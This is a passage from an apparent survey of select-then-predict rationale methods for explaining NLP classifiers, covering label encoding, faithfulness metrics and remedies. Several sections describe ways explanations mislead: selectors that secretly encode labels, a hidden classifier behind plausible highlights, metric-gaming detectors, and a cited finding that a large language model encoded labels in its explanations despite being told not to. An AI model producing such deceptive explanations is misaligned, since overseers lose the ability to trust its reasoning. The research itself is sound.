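With ten digits, L2X's 11.4% is close to guessing. On the artificial data with eleven numbers, REAL-X always selected the number that determined which others mattered. It also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to its having to predict well from random selections.

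They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on their selections for 50 X-rays, judging whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

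This is unusually direct evidence that removing a code makes selections more useful to experts. But the study had only two radiologists, and ranks don't show whether even the best selections were good enough to use. Jethani and colleagues also chose the smallest acceptable selection for each method separately, so REAL-X may have ranked higher partly because it showed more of the image.

Random masks suit text less well. In a 145-word beer review, a random mask keeps about 73 words on average and almost never fewer than 50, whereas a 10% rationale has about 15. The predictor therefore has to handle selections far shorter than those it was trained on. Training on masks that keep fewer words would fix the mismatch, but most of the words kept would be irrelevant, which is also why Liu and colleagues' random selections failed.

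### Why the test can miss a code

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built selections that pass EVAL-X but only convey a decision a classifier has already made. They first used an ordinary classifier to label film reviews, with 92.5% accuracy. From each review, they then picked the words that occur most disproportionately in training reviews with the predicted label. They used no information about how the classifier had reached that label.

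A drop in accuracy of more than ten points counted as detection. With one word per review, EVAL-X reached only 61.5% accuracy, so it detected the code. With ten words it reached 83.7%, too small a drop to count as detection, and with 100 words it almost matched the classifier. Evading detection is even easier with direct access to EVAL-X, because one can search each review for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label.

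Even when a selected word is real evidence for the label, the selector's choice can carry more information than the word does. For example, "dull" is evidence that a review is negative. Suppose that 70% of the reviews containing "dull" are negative, and the other 30% contain stronger praise. If a selector reads the whole review and picks "dull" only when the review is negative, the predictor can be certain of the label whenever it receives "dull". The word alone would justify only 70% confidence, and the selector's choice supplies the rest. A reader who sees only "dull" would think the case simpler than it was, because the selector's choice also depended on praise that the selection leaves out.

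Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by this kind of extra dependence, in which the selection predicts the label better than the selected values alone can. An explanation without encoding contains all the informative inputs used to produce it. They also prove that EVAL-X and two other existing scores fail to rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and develop a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly.

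This kind of encoding can happen without joint training. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* reports that a large language model encoded the label in its explanations of film-review sentiment even when prompted not to. Any system that reads the whole text before choosing what to show can do the same.

### Replacing the unimportant words

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) presents a method meant to disrupt codes during training. Before the rationale reaches the predictor, the method replaces some of the rationale's less important words with random ones. It measures importance by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. Full stops, commas and words like "the" score low, so the method replaces them most often. If the selector uses a comma to signal "negative",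 the method will often replace that comma, so the predictor can't rely on it. The method also avoids inserting words that strongly suggest a label.

This method takes little compute and is easy to add to existing models, and it raised F1 for agreement with human annotators by up to a relative 21%. Such agreement measures plausibility, so the gain doesn't show that the codes are gone. The method also leaves some codes untouched. Replacing a word doesn't change its position, so the code in which a first word means "negative" would still work if the predictor can see positions. A code made of colour words might also survive, because colours are less common than punctuation and so less likely to be replaced.

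*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* compares noise injection with the standard model on beer reviews, with mixed results. Noise injection raised F1 for appearance at all three lengths tested. For aroma, it raised F1 at one length and lowered it at two, and for palate it lowered F1 by 9 to 13 points at every length. The comparison used small recurrent networks, whereas Storek and colleagues designed noise injection mainly to make powerful selectors such as BERT usable.

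### Bounds from an adversarial selector

None of these remedies guarantees that the selected words are informative. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2022) proves such a guarantee by borrowing from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted source. The predictor is called Arthur and the selector Merlin. A second selector, Morgana, picks features from the same inputs to make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which selector a feature came from and may answer "Don't know!".

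Their illustration uses pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send the sea from every boat picture and the sky from every island picture, and Arthur would classify them all correctly from uninformative features. But Morgana can send the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then get correct answers only by sending something that appears in just one class, such as the boat.

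Researchers can measure how well this works by estimating two probabilities on test data. Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features, and soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to make Arthur choose the wrong class.

The main theorem combines them. Suppose Arthur plays as well as possible against the strongest Morgana, and let ε be the share of inputs on which he either fails to give the right class with Merlin's feature or gives the wrong class with Morgana's. Then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data.

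For the data as a whole, the natural measure is precision, here the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. In the film review example, the precision of "dull" is 0.7, however cleverly the selector uses it. Wäldchen and colleagues show that

average information in a feature ≥ H(class) − H_b(average precision)

where H(class) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With two equally common classes and an average precision of 0.95, each selection carries at least 0.71 of the one bit needed.

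A small ε doesn't ensure high precision on the whole dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a set of 14 pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails on only two pictures, so ε is 1/7. But each fish or fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it gives no information about the class on its own.

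A bound for the whole dataset has to account for how unevenly features cluster in this way, which is hard to calculate for realistic data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that this unevenness can't exceed the number of possible features per input, but that number is 17 trillion if a feature is any ten words from a 100-word text. The bound is much more useful when the selector has few options, such as when it can only pick a single phrase.

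The theory also covers only two classes, and the experiments used two small datasets. In practice, Arthur may also seem hard to mislead only because Morgana was too weak to find the misleading features during training.

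## What a minimal sufficient selection leaves out

A rationale can be an incomplete account of a prediction even when the selected words are real evidence. Suppose a review praises a beer's smell in three places, and any one of those passages is enough for a positive prediction. The selector can stop after one, since selecting more would increase the sparsity penalty. The rationale then omits the other two passages, although a model with access to the full text would probably use them too.

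### Several minimal rationales for one prediction

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to find such separate pieces of evidence in a trained network. They look for sufficient input subsets. Each is a set of words that keeps the network's output above a chosen threshold when all other words are masked, and from which no word can be dropped. The method has three steps:

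1. Mask the word whose removal lowers the output least, and repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and start again with the remaining words, until they no longer support the decision.

In one beer review with a high predicted rating for aroma, the method found three subsets with no words in common. The reviewer calls the smell "phenomenal" and lists vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, toffee and more, so the review contained plenty of evidence for a high rating.

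If three phrases are each sufficient for the prediction, a select-then-predict model has to choose among them, and the sparsity penalty is a poor basis for the choice. If the phrases are the same length, their penalties are equal and their prediction losses nearly equal, so the choice may depend on the model's random initialization. If one phrase is a word shorter, the penalty favours it even if another phrase raised the full-text prediction more.

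A single rationale also doesn't show how the model combines its evidence. Carter and colleagues show that their method returns several subsets when a model needs any one of several patterns, and one large subset when it needs all of them. But a model that accepts any of three passages can produce the same short rationale as a model that ignores two of them. A reader who sees only that rationale can't tell whether the prediction would have changed if the reviewer had left the passage out.

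Most of the beer reviews had only one or two sufficient subsets, so three is unusual. But the method undercounts because its subsets can't overlap. If a review contains four mild compliments and any two are enough, there are six minimal pairs, but the method returns at most two.

Carter and colleagues also believe rationales should be sparse, but they show the reader the whole collection of subsets. For aroma, the median subset was 3.9% of the text, so three subsets of that size would take up roughly 12%. The main drawback is computing time. For a 145-word review, the first step alone requires 10,585 runs of the network, although many can run in parallel.

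### Why more evidence barely lowers the loss

Without a penalty, a selector would have some reason to include all three passages, but often a very weak one. Take an imaginary classifier that gives a review a 50% chance of being positive when it receives no words. Each passage of praise adds 3 to the log-odds, the score that the classifier converts into a probability. The three passages are equally strong, but their effects on the loss are very different:

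| Passages selected | Probability of "positive" | Prediction loss | Reduction from the latest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | – |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The second passage reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much as the first, so the best selection contains exactly one passage for any per-passage penalty between 0.046 and 0.645.

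In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues use this argument to explain why restoring the last of the marked words in beer reviews improved predictions so little. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the usual training objective. The flattening of probabilities near 1 is one cause, and mutual information itself can be another. For two parts of a rationale, R₁ and R₂, and a label Y,

I(Y; R₂ | R₁) = I(Y; R₁, R₂) − I(Y; R₁) ≤ I(Y; R₂)

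The left side is what R₂ adds once the selector has found R₁. The inequality holds when the two parts together are no more informative than the sum of what each provides alone. Repeated evidence typically meets this condition. Words that work only in combination, such as "not" and "bad", may not, because the second word may add more than it would alone. The usual objective therefore gives a selector more reason to complete a phrase than to add a second phrase with the same message.

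Liu and colleagues' method, N2R, trains the selector to maximize the norm (length) of the vector that the predictor computes from the selected words, instead of training it on prediction loss. The predictor still learns from the labels. The method draws on earlier findings that a network's weights respond strongly only to certain directions in its input. Features that the network has learned to use tend to produce long vectors, while unfamiliar input produces vectors close to zero.

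As Liu and colleagues restored more of the words that people had marked, the norm in a trained predictor kept rising, and it rose faster towards the end. The prediction loss showed the opposite pattern, so they also tried combining the two, using the prediction loss to guide the selector early in training and the norm later. The table gives F1 for agreement with human annotations at a selection rate of about 15%. A2I is the adversarial method from the previous section.

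| Reviews | Original method | A2I | N2R | N2R plus prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination was best on all four datasets. The improvement for aroma is less certain, because the original method's F1 had a standard deviation of 10.4 across five runs. These results support the claim that the prediction loss is a poor guide to the rest of a rationale. But N2R still uses a penalty that keeps the selection near a preset length, so it improves which words are selected but can't include evidence that doesn't fit within that length. The norm also depends on what the predictor has learned, and the predictor learns only from the selector's choices.

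### A third network that receives the complement

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* takes a more direct approach, which is to penalise the selector for leaving evidence behind. It adds a complement predictor, a network that predicts the label from the unselected words. As a formula, the comprehensiveness condition from the first section is

H(Y | complement) ≥ H(Y | rationale) + h

where H is uncertainty and the designer sets the margin h. Both predictors learn to minimise their own prediction losses, L_p for the rationale and L_c for the complement. The selector minimises

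L_p + λ_g · max(0, L_p − L_c + h) + λ_s · max(0, selected words − s) + λ_c · max(0, switches − c)

The second term is zero when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by at least h. Otherwise, the selector can reduce it by moving evidence from the complement into the rationale. The last two terms penalise only selections that exceed the limits s and c. The researchers call this a three-player game, because the selector cooperates with one predictor and competes with the other.

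The same term discourages label encoding, because a selector that signals the label by picking punctuation leaves the real evidence in the unselected text. It doesn't work in every case, as the next section explains.

The paper proves that a selection rule that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of this objective, because each condition minimizes the corresponding term. The proof assumes that both predictors can extract all the information in the words they receive. It does not show that training will find the optimum, or that a rule meeting all three conditions exists. In the review with three passages of praise, no selection can be comprehensive if the length limit allows only one passage. The selection then depends on the weights λ_g and λ_s, which the designer chooses.

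The experiments give some idea of how much short rationales leave out. On beer reviews covering several aspects, a classifier with the full text was 87.59% accurate. Lei and colleagues' model reached 82.05% with 10% of the words, and 83.45% with the third network added. When both versions selected 20% of the words, recall was 79.98% without the third network and 85.16% with it.

A harder test used only the sentences about appearance, with rationales averaging eight words. The label-aware selector in the table receives a classifier's predicted label as an extra input.

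| Selection method | Accuracy from the rationale (%) | Accuracy from the complement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei and colleagues, with third network | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label-aware selector, with third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The label-aware selector left more evidence in the complement than a random selection did, which fits the earlier finding that it was passing on the label. The third network reduced the complement's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%, a large improvement, but only to about the level of the original model, where adding the third network made a difference of just 1.4 points. In every case, accuracy on the complement was still far above the 51.3% for an empty one, probably because eight words were too few to hold all the evidence.

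The researchers also showed two people reviews with the rationale masked. The evaluators guessed the sentiment and then judged whether the remaining text was enough to tell, answering "unknown" if it wasn't. They answered "unknown" for 54.0% of the reviews masked by the label-aware model with the third network, compared with 43.5% for the model of Lei and colleagues. Their guesses were right 58.0% and 63.5% of the time, respectively, where 50% is chance. Both differences favour the new model, but it differs from the old one in two ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The evaluators still thought the remaining text was enough in 46% of the reviews masked by the new model.

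On questions from the AskUbuntu forum, the words left out of the rationale (its complement) sometimes gave better results than the rationale itself. When the model of Lei and colleagues selected 20% of each question, its mean average precision was 43.64 using the rationales and 47.84 using the complements. With the third network added, the rationales scored 48.58 and the complements 46.13. The researchers attribute the high complement scores partly to the large number of informative words in these questions.

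### When the short cue is a spurious one

A selector may also leave out the right evidence because something else predicts the label equally well. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a beer review with a positive rating for smell. The review contains a sentence about smell, a sentence about taste and mouthfeel, and a favourable overall verdict. Only the sentence about smell explains the rating, but all three predict it because ratings for different aspects of a beer are correlated.

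In the numerical version, each of the three sentences is positive or negative, and its sentiment matches the smell rating 90% of the time. If the sentences are equally long, selecting the right one gives no lower prediction loss or sparsity penalty than selecting either of the others. If a spurious cue is shorter, the penalty favours it.

Their remedy requires data from different groups, such as different brands of beer. Suppose the sentence about smell is positive in 50% of one brand's reviews and 60% of another's, and matches the rating 90% of the time in both. For the second brand, a positive overall verdict comes with a positive rating 92.6% of the time, but a negative verdict comes with a negative rating only 86.7% of the time. The relation between the verdict and the rating differs between the brands, which shows that the verdict is an indirect cue.

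INVRAT gives the rationale to two predictors, but only one also receives the example's group. If having the group as input improves the predictions, the rationale contains cues whose relation to the label varies between groups. The selector's loss rises with the gap in performance between the two predictors, so training steers it towards evidence whose relation to the label is stable across groups.

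To test this, Chang and colleagues inserted commas and full stops into film reviews. The inserted punctuation usually matched the label in the training reviews but usually pointed to the wrong label in the test reviews. The method of Lei and colleagues selected the inserted punctuation in 78.24% of the test reviews and was 72.25% accurate on the test set. INVRAT never selected the inserted punctuation and was 87.05% accurate. The first method's selections left out better evidence, namely the ordinary words of praise and criticism in the reviews.

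They also trained models on beer reviews whose ratings were strongly correlated, the kind that Lei and colleagues had removed. With 20-word rationales for appearance, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Prediction accuracy (%) | F1 with human marking |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 77.70 | 12.31 |
| Three-player game | 82.56 | 14.47 |
| INVRAT | 81.30 | 53.48 |

The three-player game was the most accurate of the three methods, but its rationales were mostly about something else. Chang and colleagues point out that it would also fail on the film reviews with added punctuation. Any punctuation mark left in the complement would help the complement predictor, so the selector would have to include every mark.

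Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the rationale. Punctuation in a rationale can correctly show that the model relies on a spurious cue, as the hospital's name does in the radiology example. Chang and colleagues accept this, but they want rationales that explain the rating itself. A sparsity penalty serves neither purpose well, because it can exclude some cues the model would use and still keep a spurious one.

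### How length changes the scores

Measures of a rationale's quality depend heavily on its length. The cap on F1 described earlier also applies to recall. People marked about 18% of the average beer review for appearance, so a selector that keeps 10% of the text can't exceed 56% recall. A selector that keeps 20% can find every marked word, but its precision can't exceed 90%. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore reports only precision at 10% and only recall at 20%.

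The results for INVRAT show the same effect. Its precision and recall for appearance imply that annotators marked about 23 or 24 words per review, so a ten-word rationale could not achieve recall above about 43%. INVRAT's recall was 20.93% with ten-word rationales and 69.23% with 30-word rationales, while its precision rose slightly, from 49.54% to 54.03%. INVRAT would have looked much worse in a study that tested only the shortest rationales.

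Length matters just as much for ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, which measure how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the rationale or only the complement. For the imaginary classifier with three equally strong passages, they are:

| Passages in the rationale | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
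| 2 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.500 |

Both scores improve as the rationale grows, and the full text would get the best scores here, so they can't be used to tell whether a rationale is too long. Comprehensiveness also stays close to zero until the rationale includes the last passage. DeYoung and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the selected words did not influence the prediction. That would be wrong here, because a passage that accounts for a third of the evidence scores only 0.002.

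Real film reviews also contain a lot of repeated evidence. When Hsia and colleagues removed the 10% of words that explanation methods ranked highest, the classifier's average confidence in its original prediction was still 77.7%. Given only those words, its average confidence was 85.8%. Some of the confidence that remained after the removal may reflect poor rankings, and some may be a response to the odd, incomplete text.

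For methods that give every word an importance score, someone has to decide how many top words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also proposed an average over several lengths:

aggregate comprehensiveness = [1/(|B| + 1)] · Σ_k [p(full text) − p(full text without the top k words)]

Here B is a set of cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words), and the sum also includes a cut-off of zero. Aggregate sufficiency works the same way. Using several cut-offs avoids relying on one arbitrary length, but the choice of cut-offs still matters. Sun recently used the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones. With such low cut-offs, a method gets little credit for finding the second and third pieces of repeated evidence.

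### Adjusting for the model's default answer

The scores also depend on what the model predicts from no words at all. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the example of a harmless Wikipedia comment, which a classifier correctly labels as containing no personal attack. An empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient, because the classifier gives the same answer to an empty text. They therefore divide by the difference between the predictions for the full text and for the empty one:

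- normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(full text) − p(rationale alone)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]
- normalised comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(complement)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

The adjustment sets negative differences to zero and puts sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the same scale, from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. An empty rationale now scores 0 for sufficiency. With one of the three passages selected, the imaginary classifier scores 0.91 for sufficiency and 0.005 for comprehensiveness, so the adjustment doesn't solve the problem of repeated evidence.

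Carton and colleagues propose removing random words from a rationale and plotting how quickly its sufficiency and comprehensiveness fall. If a rationale contains repeated evidence, its sufficiency falls slowly because the remaining words are still enough. Its comprehensiveness falls quickly because each removed word adds evidence to the text outside the rationale. Human rationales showed this pattern in all three datasets where the task was to classify a single text, including both sets of film reviews. Rationales for checking claims and answering questions contained less repetition and more words that depended on one another.

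Minimal selections seem to lose the most in sentiment analysis, the task researchers have most often used to test sparse rationales. People can leave out repeated evidence too. Carton and colleagues show a comment containing two personal attacks, of which the annotator marked only one, despite instructions to mark them all. The marked words scored 1.0 for sufficiency, the best possible, but only 0.001 for comprehensiveness.

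Comparing scores between models is risky even after these adjustments. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) describes two simple models, each with an explanation that describes it perfectly. The model that relies on fewer features scores better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A researcher comparing models by these scores could conclude that one model's explanation is more faithful when the model just relies on fewer features.

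Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations of the same prediction differently. Suppose a review contains three two-word phrases of praise, and each word has little effect on the model's prediction without the other word in its phrase. A rationale with one whole phrase and one spare word scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. A rationale with one word from each phrase does the reverse, because its words have little effect on their own but removing them from the review breaks up every phrase. Both rationales contain three words, so the sparsity penalty is the same. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of score is not neutral and that researchers should justify it by the explanation's purpose.

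### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can score well on both measures without giving better explanations. Their method relies on the fact that a rationale on its own and a review with its rationale removed (the complement) both look unlike an ordinary review. They trained a detector to tell the three kinds of text apart and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The classifier handles ordinary reviews as before, but the system reports 100% confidence in the original label when the detector finds a rationale on its own and 0% when it finds a complement.

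The predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stay the same, but the scores change substantially. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score.

The three-player game and similar methods train a selector partly on how well a network predicts from incomplete text, so some of their gains could come from how networks react to such text. The human evaluation in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is therefore useful, because it tested whether people could still find evidence in the words the selector left out.

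## Whether the selected words show how the model decided

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because they depend on how a network responds to incomplete text. A select-then-predict model seems to offer stronger evidence, because its predictor never receives the unselected words. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* calls this advantage "certification of exclusion", and Dai and Goebel still describe such rationales as faithful for this reason.

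Highlights on an ordinary classifier can't guarantee that the prediction depended only on the highlighted words. As Jain and colleagues explain, the vector that a network like BERT computes for one word may contain information from any other word in the text. A large attention weight on "amber" could therefore reflect something in a different sentence. Removing the unselected words before the predictor runs prevents this, however complicated the predictor is.

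The guarantee could be very useful to someone who suspects that a model relies on sensitive information, such as a person's gender. If no word in the rationale indicates gender, the predictor received no word that does. But the selector received the whole text, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model as a whole.

### FRESH and what separate training secures

Jain and colleagues make the strongest claim of faithfulness by construction for their method, FRESH, which trains the two networks separately. A full-text classifier scores words by importance, and a new predictor then learns from the highest-scoring words.

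The importance scores can come from any method, even one that misidentifies which words the full-text classifier used. Jain and colleagues argue that the extracts still faithfully explain the new predictor, because they are its only input.

The table compares FRESH with BERT-based versions of the two main joint methods. It gives F1 for predicting the label, using the best version of each method.

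| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

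FRESH lost little accuracy on most datasets, and its results were much steadier. On the film review sentences, the jointly trained method of Lei and colleagues scored between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on the random seed, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison favours FRESH a little, because the table reports the best of four versions of FRESH and the best of two for the others. The joint methods also tended to select everything or nothing, and Jain and colleagues had to cut these methods' selections to the required length at test time.

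Jain and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label 100 film reviews from the extracts alone. The majority answer was right for 92% of reviews when workers saw FRESH's best continuous extracts, 99% when they saw passages that people had marked, and 84% when they saw a random stretch of the review. Correct labels from readers are therefore weak evidence that the selector chose well, and even weaker evidence that the extract shows how the model decided.

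Training the two networks separately stops them from developing a code together, but the predictor can still exploit any pattern already in the selections. The earlier test on masks alone suggests that such patterns exist.

The bigger gap is that FRESH explains only its last step, the predictor, and not the more accurate full-text classifier. That classifier had already learned to predict the label, and its scores determined which words the predictor received. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected" and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses the words it receives.

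### A classifier hidden inside the selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, turn this gap into a general objection. They build a select-then-predict model in three steps:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. A selector picks the first word if the decision is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
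3. A second classifier learns to reproduce the decision from the selected words.

The result is about as accurate as the first classifier, which makes the real decision. A reader would notice that something was wrong with these rationales, so Zheng and colleagues change the second step. The selector now picks the three most positive or most negative words in the text, whichever match the decision. They then propose training a single network to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selector, which would produce a normal-looking select-then-predict model whose highlights seem reasonable.

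In the earlier film review example, the imaginary classifier called the review negative because of the word "waste". If that classifier were hidden inside such a selector, the rationale would include "horrendous", and the predictor would correctly output "negative" from it. The reader would have accurate information about what the predictor received but would still have the wrong idea of why the model called the review negative.

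Requiring a comprehensive rationale doesn't solve the problem, because the selector can return all the relevant evidence along with its original cue of one or two opening words, while the predictor uses only the cue. The words left out then contain no evidence, as the three-player game requires. Zheng and colleagues point out that the extra words help disguise the problem by making the model look more reasonable.

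Their construction shows that the design permits a hidden decision, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, provide some evidence on training, though for networks that process graphs (points joined by links). They prove that several select-then-predict models can reach the best possible accuracy while highlighting parts of the input that have nothing to do with the label. They also deliberately trained models to do this. In one sentiment test, they trained models to highlight punctuation marks that appeared in every text, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Existing faithfulness metrics often failed to reject the planted explanations. Azzolin and colleagues report that such explanations can also arise without manipulation.

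Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Like a rationale, the vector condenses the input, and similar images tend to have similar vectors, but few people would call it an explanation, because a black box produced it. The comparison is a little unfair to rationales, because people can read them and see which words the final step did not use, but it holds for the model as a whole. If nobody understands why the selector chose these words, accepting the rationale requires the same trust in a black box as accepting an ordinary prediction.

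### Changing one word

Zheng and colleagues then tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained two models, one from Lei and colleagues and one from Bastings and colleagues, on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes. Both models selected roughly a quarter of the words.

The researchers replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. BERT proposed 30 words that would fit the gap, and they accepted the most likely one that a dictionary database also listed as a synonym or another form of the original. For example, "piece" became "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". Graduate students checked 100 of the changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. In all 91, they thought the original rationale was still adequate.

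Zheng and colleagues counted only cases where the model's prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' model and in 22.6% for Lei and colleagues' model.

| | Bastings and colleagues | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Rationale changed | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Exactly one word entered or left the rationale | 25.5% | 21.4% |
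| Share of selection changes at the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

Most of these changes were small. In the model of Lei and colleagues, the selector usually treated a word and its replacement differently, which is not very surprising. The other model is more troubling, because over 70% of its selection changes involved words that the researchers hadn't replaced, often five or more words away from the replacement. The changes were also spread across most sentences.

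Some replacements were less harmless than the human check suggests. In the examples that Zheng and colleagues print, "takes" becomes "take" and "is" becomes "be", which leaves the sentence ungrammatical. A selector might react to the error even though the sentiment is the same.

An unstable rationale can still be faithful, because if a small change to a sentence makes the model use different words, the rationale has to change too. When two words are about equally useful, a sparsity penalty also encourages the selector to drop one of them, and a tiny change elsewhere in the sentence could change which one it drops. The test does show that a reader can't safely generalise from one rationale to the next, even for nearly identical sentences.

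A small user study supports this. Graduate students who knew machine learning looked at ten examples of how changing a word affected a model's rationale. They then saw 20 new sentence pairs, each with two possible sets of highlights, and had to say which set was real. Together they got 45 of 80 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in six.

The task was hard, since ten examples are few and the differences were often a single word. A person might understand that a selector favours adjectives of praise and still fail this test. The study also didn't compare these selectors with one that people understood. The result fits the claim that people can't predict these selectors, but four participants' answers don't establish it.

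### When the selector decides and the predictor agrees

Jacovi and Goldberg had described a similar failure, which they call the dominant selector. The selector bases its decision on one part of the text, then passes the predictor a different part that it has learned will lead to the same decision. Unlike a code made of punctuation, the selected words are real evidence, but the selector didn't base its decision on them.

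One of their examples is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned from human annotations which words people cite as reasons, and people avoid citing a country, so it selects "disappointed" and the predictor answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. The guarantee that the predictor never sees excluded words holds here, but it gives false reassurance to anyone checking the model for bias.

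Their other example is a real product review of about 150 words. The reviewer calls a book holder nice, strong and sturdy, but says that it is a little too expensive and that its clamps tend to fall off. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both classify the review as positive. One selects only the word "nice", while the other selects a much longer set of passages that summarize the review.

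Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the one-word rationale is easier to read, but they consider it far less useful. The word "nice" alone doesn't make a review with this many good and bad points positive. Some part of the model had to weigh those points against each other, and in the first model only the selector could have done so. In the second model, the predictor could have done it, and the reader can at least see the text it had to work with.

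They test the usefulness of a rationale by asking what a person could do with it. Suppose a user objects that the holder's sturdiness shouldn't have affected the rating. The user can't tell from the one-word rationale "nice" whether it did. A developer who wants to fix a wrong prediction needs to know whether the model relied on the wrong text or made the wrong prediction from the right text, and the rationale doesn't show that either.

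This is a serious problem for the sparsity penalty, because the penalty favours the first model. As the selection shrinks, the guarantee of exclusion covers more words and looks more impressive. But more of the decision also moves from the predictor to the selector, whose choices the rationale doesn't explain. When the selector passes on only one word out of 150, it has largely made the decision already.

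The selector that produced the longer rationale could also have decided first and then chosen passages to match. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a highlight either as a summary made before the decision or as evidence for a decision already made. A select-then-predict model appears to provide such a summary but can't guarantee it, because training rewards the selector for anticipating the answer. A true summary would need a selector with no access to the task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that had one.

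### Deciding first and checking the evidence afterwards

Their remedy is to accept the second reading and reverse the order:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. A selector picks words that support this answer.
3. The predictor classifies the selected words alone, to verify that it gives the same answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this predict-select-verify. The selector can't influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. This also avoids any loss of accuracy, whereas select-then-predict models are often noticeably less accurate. They calculate that FRESH made 90% more errors than a full-text model when sorting film-review sentences into two classes, and 50% more when sorting news by topic. They note that people can point to their reasons without judging any worse.

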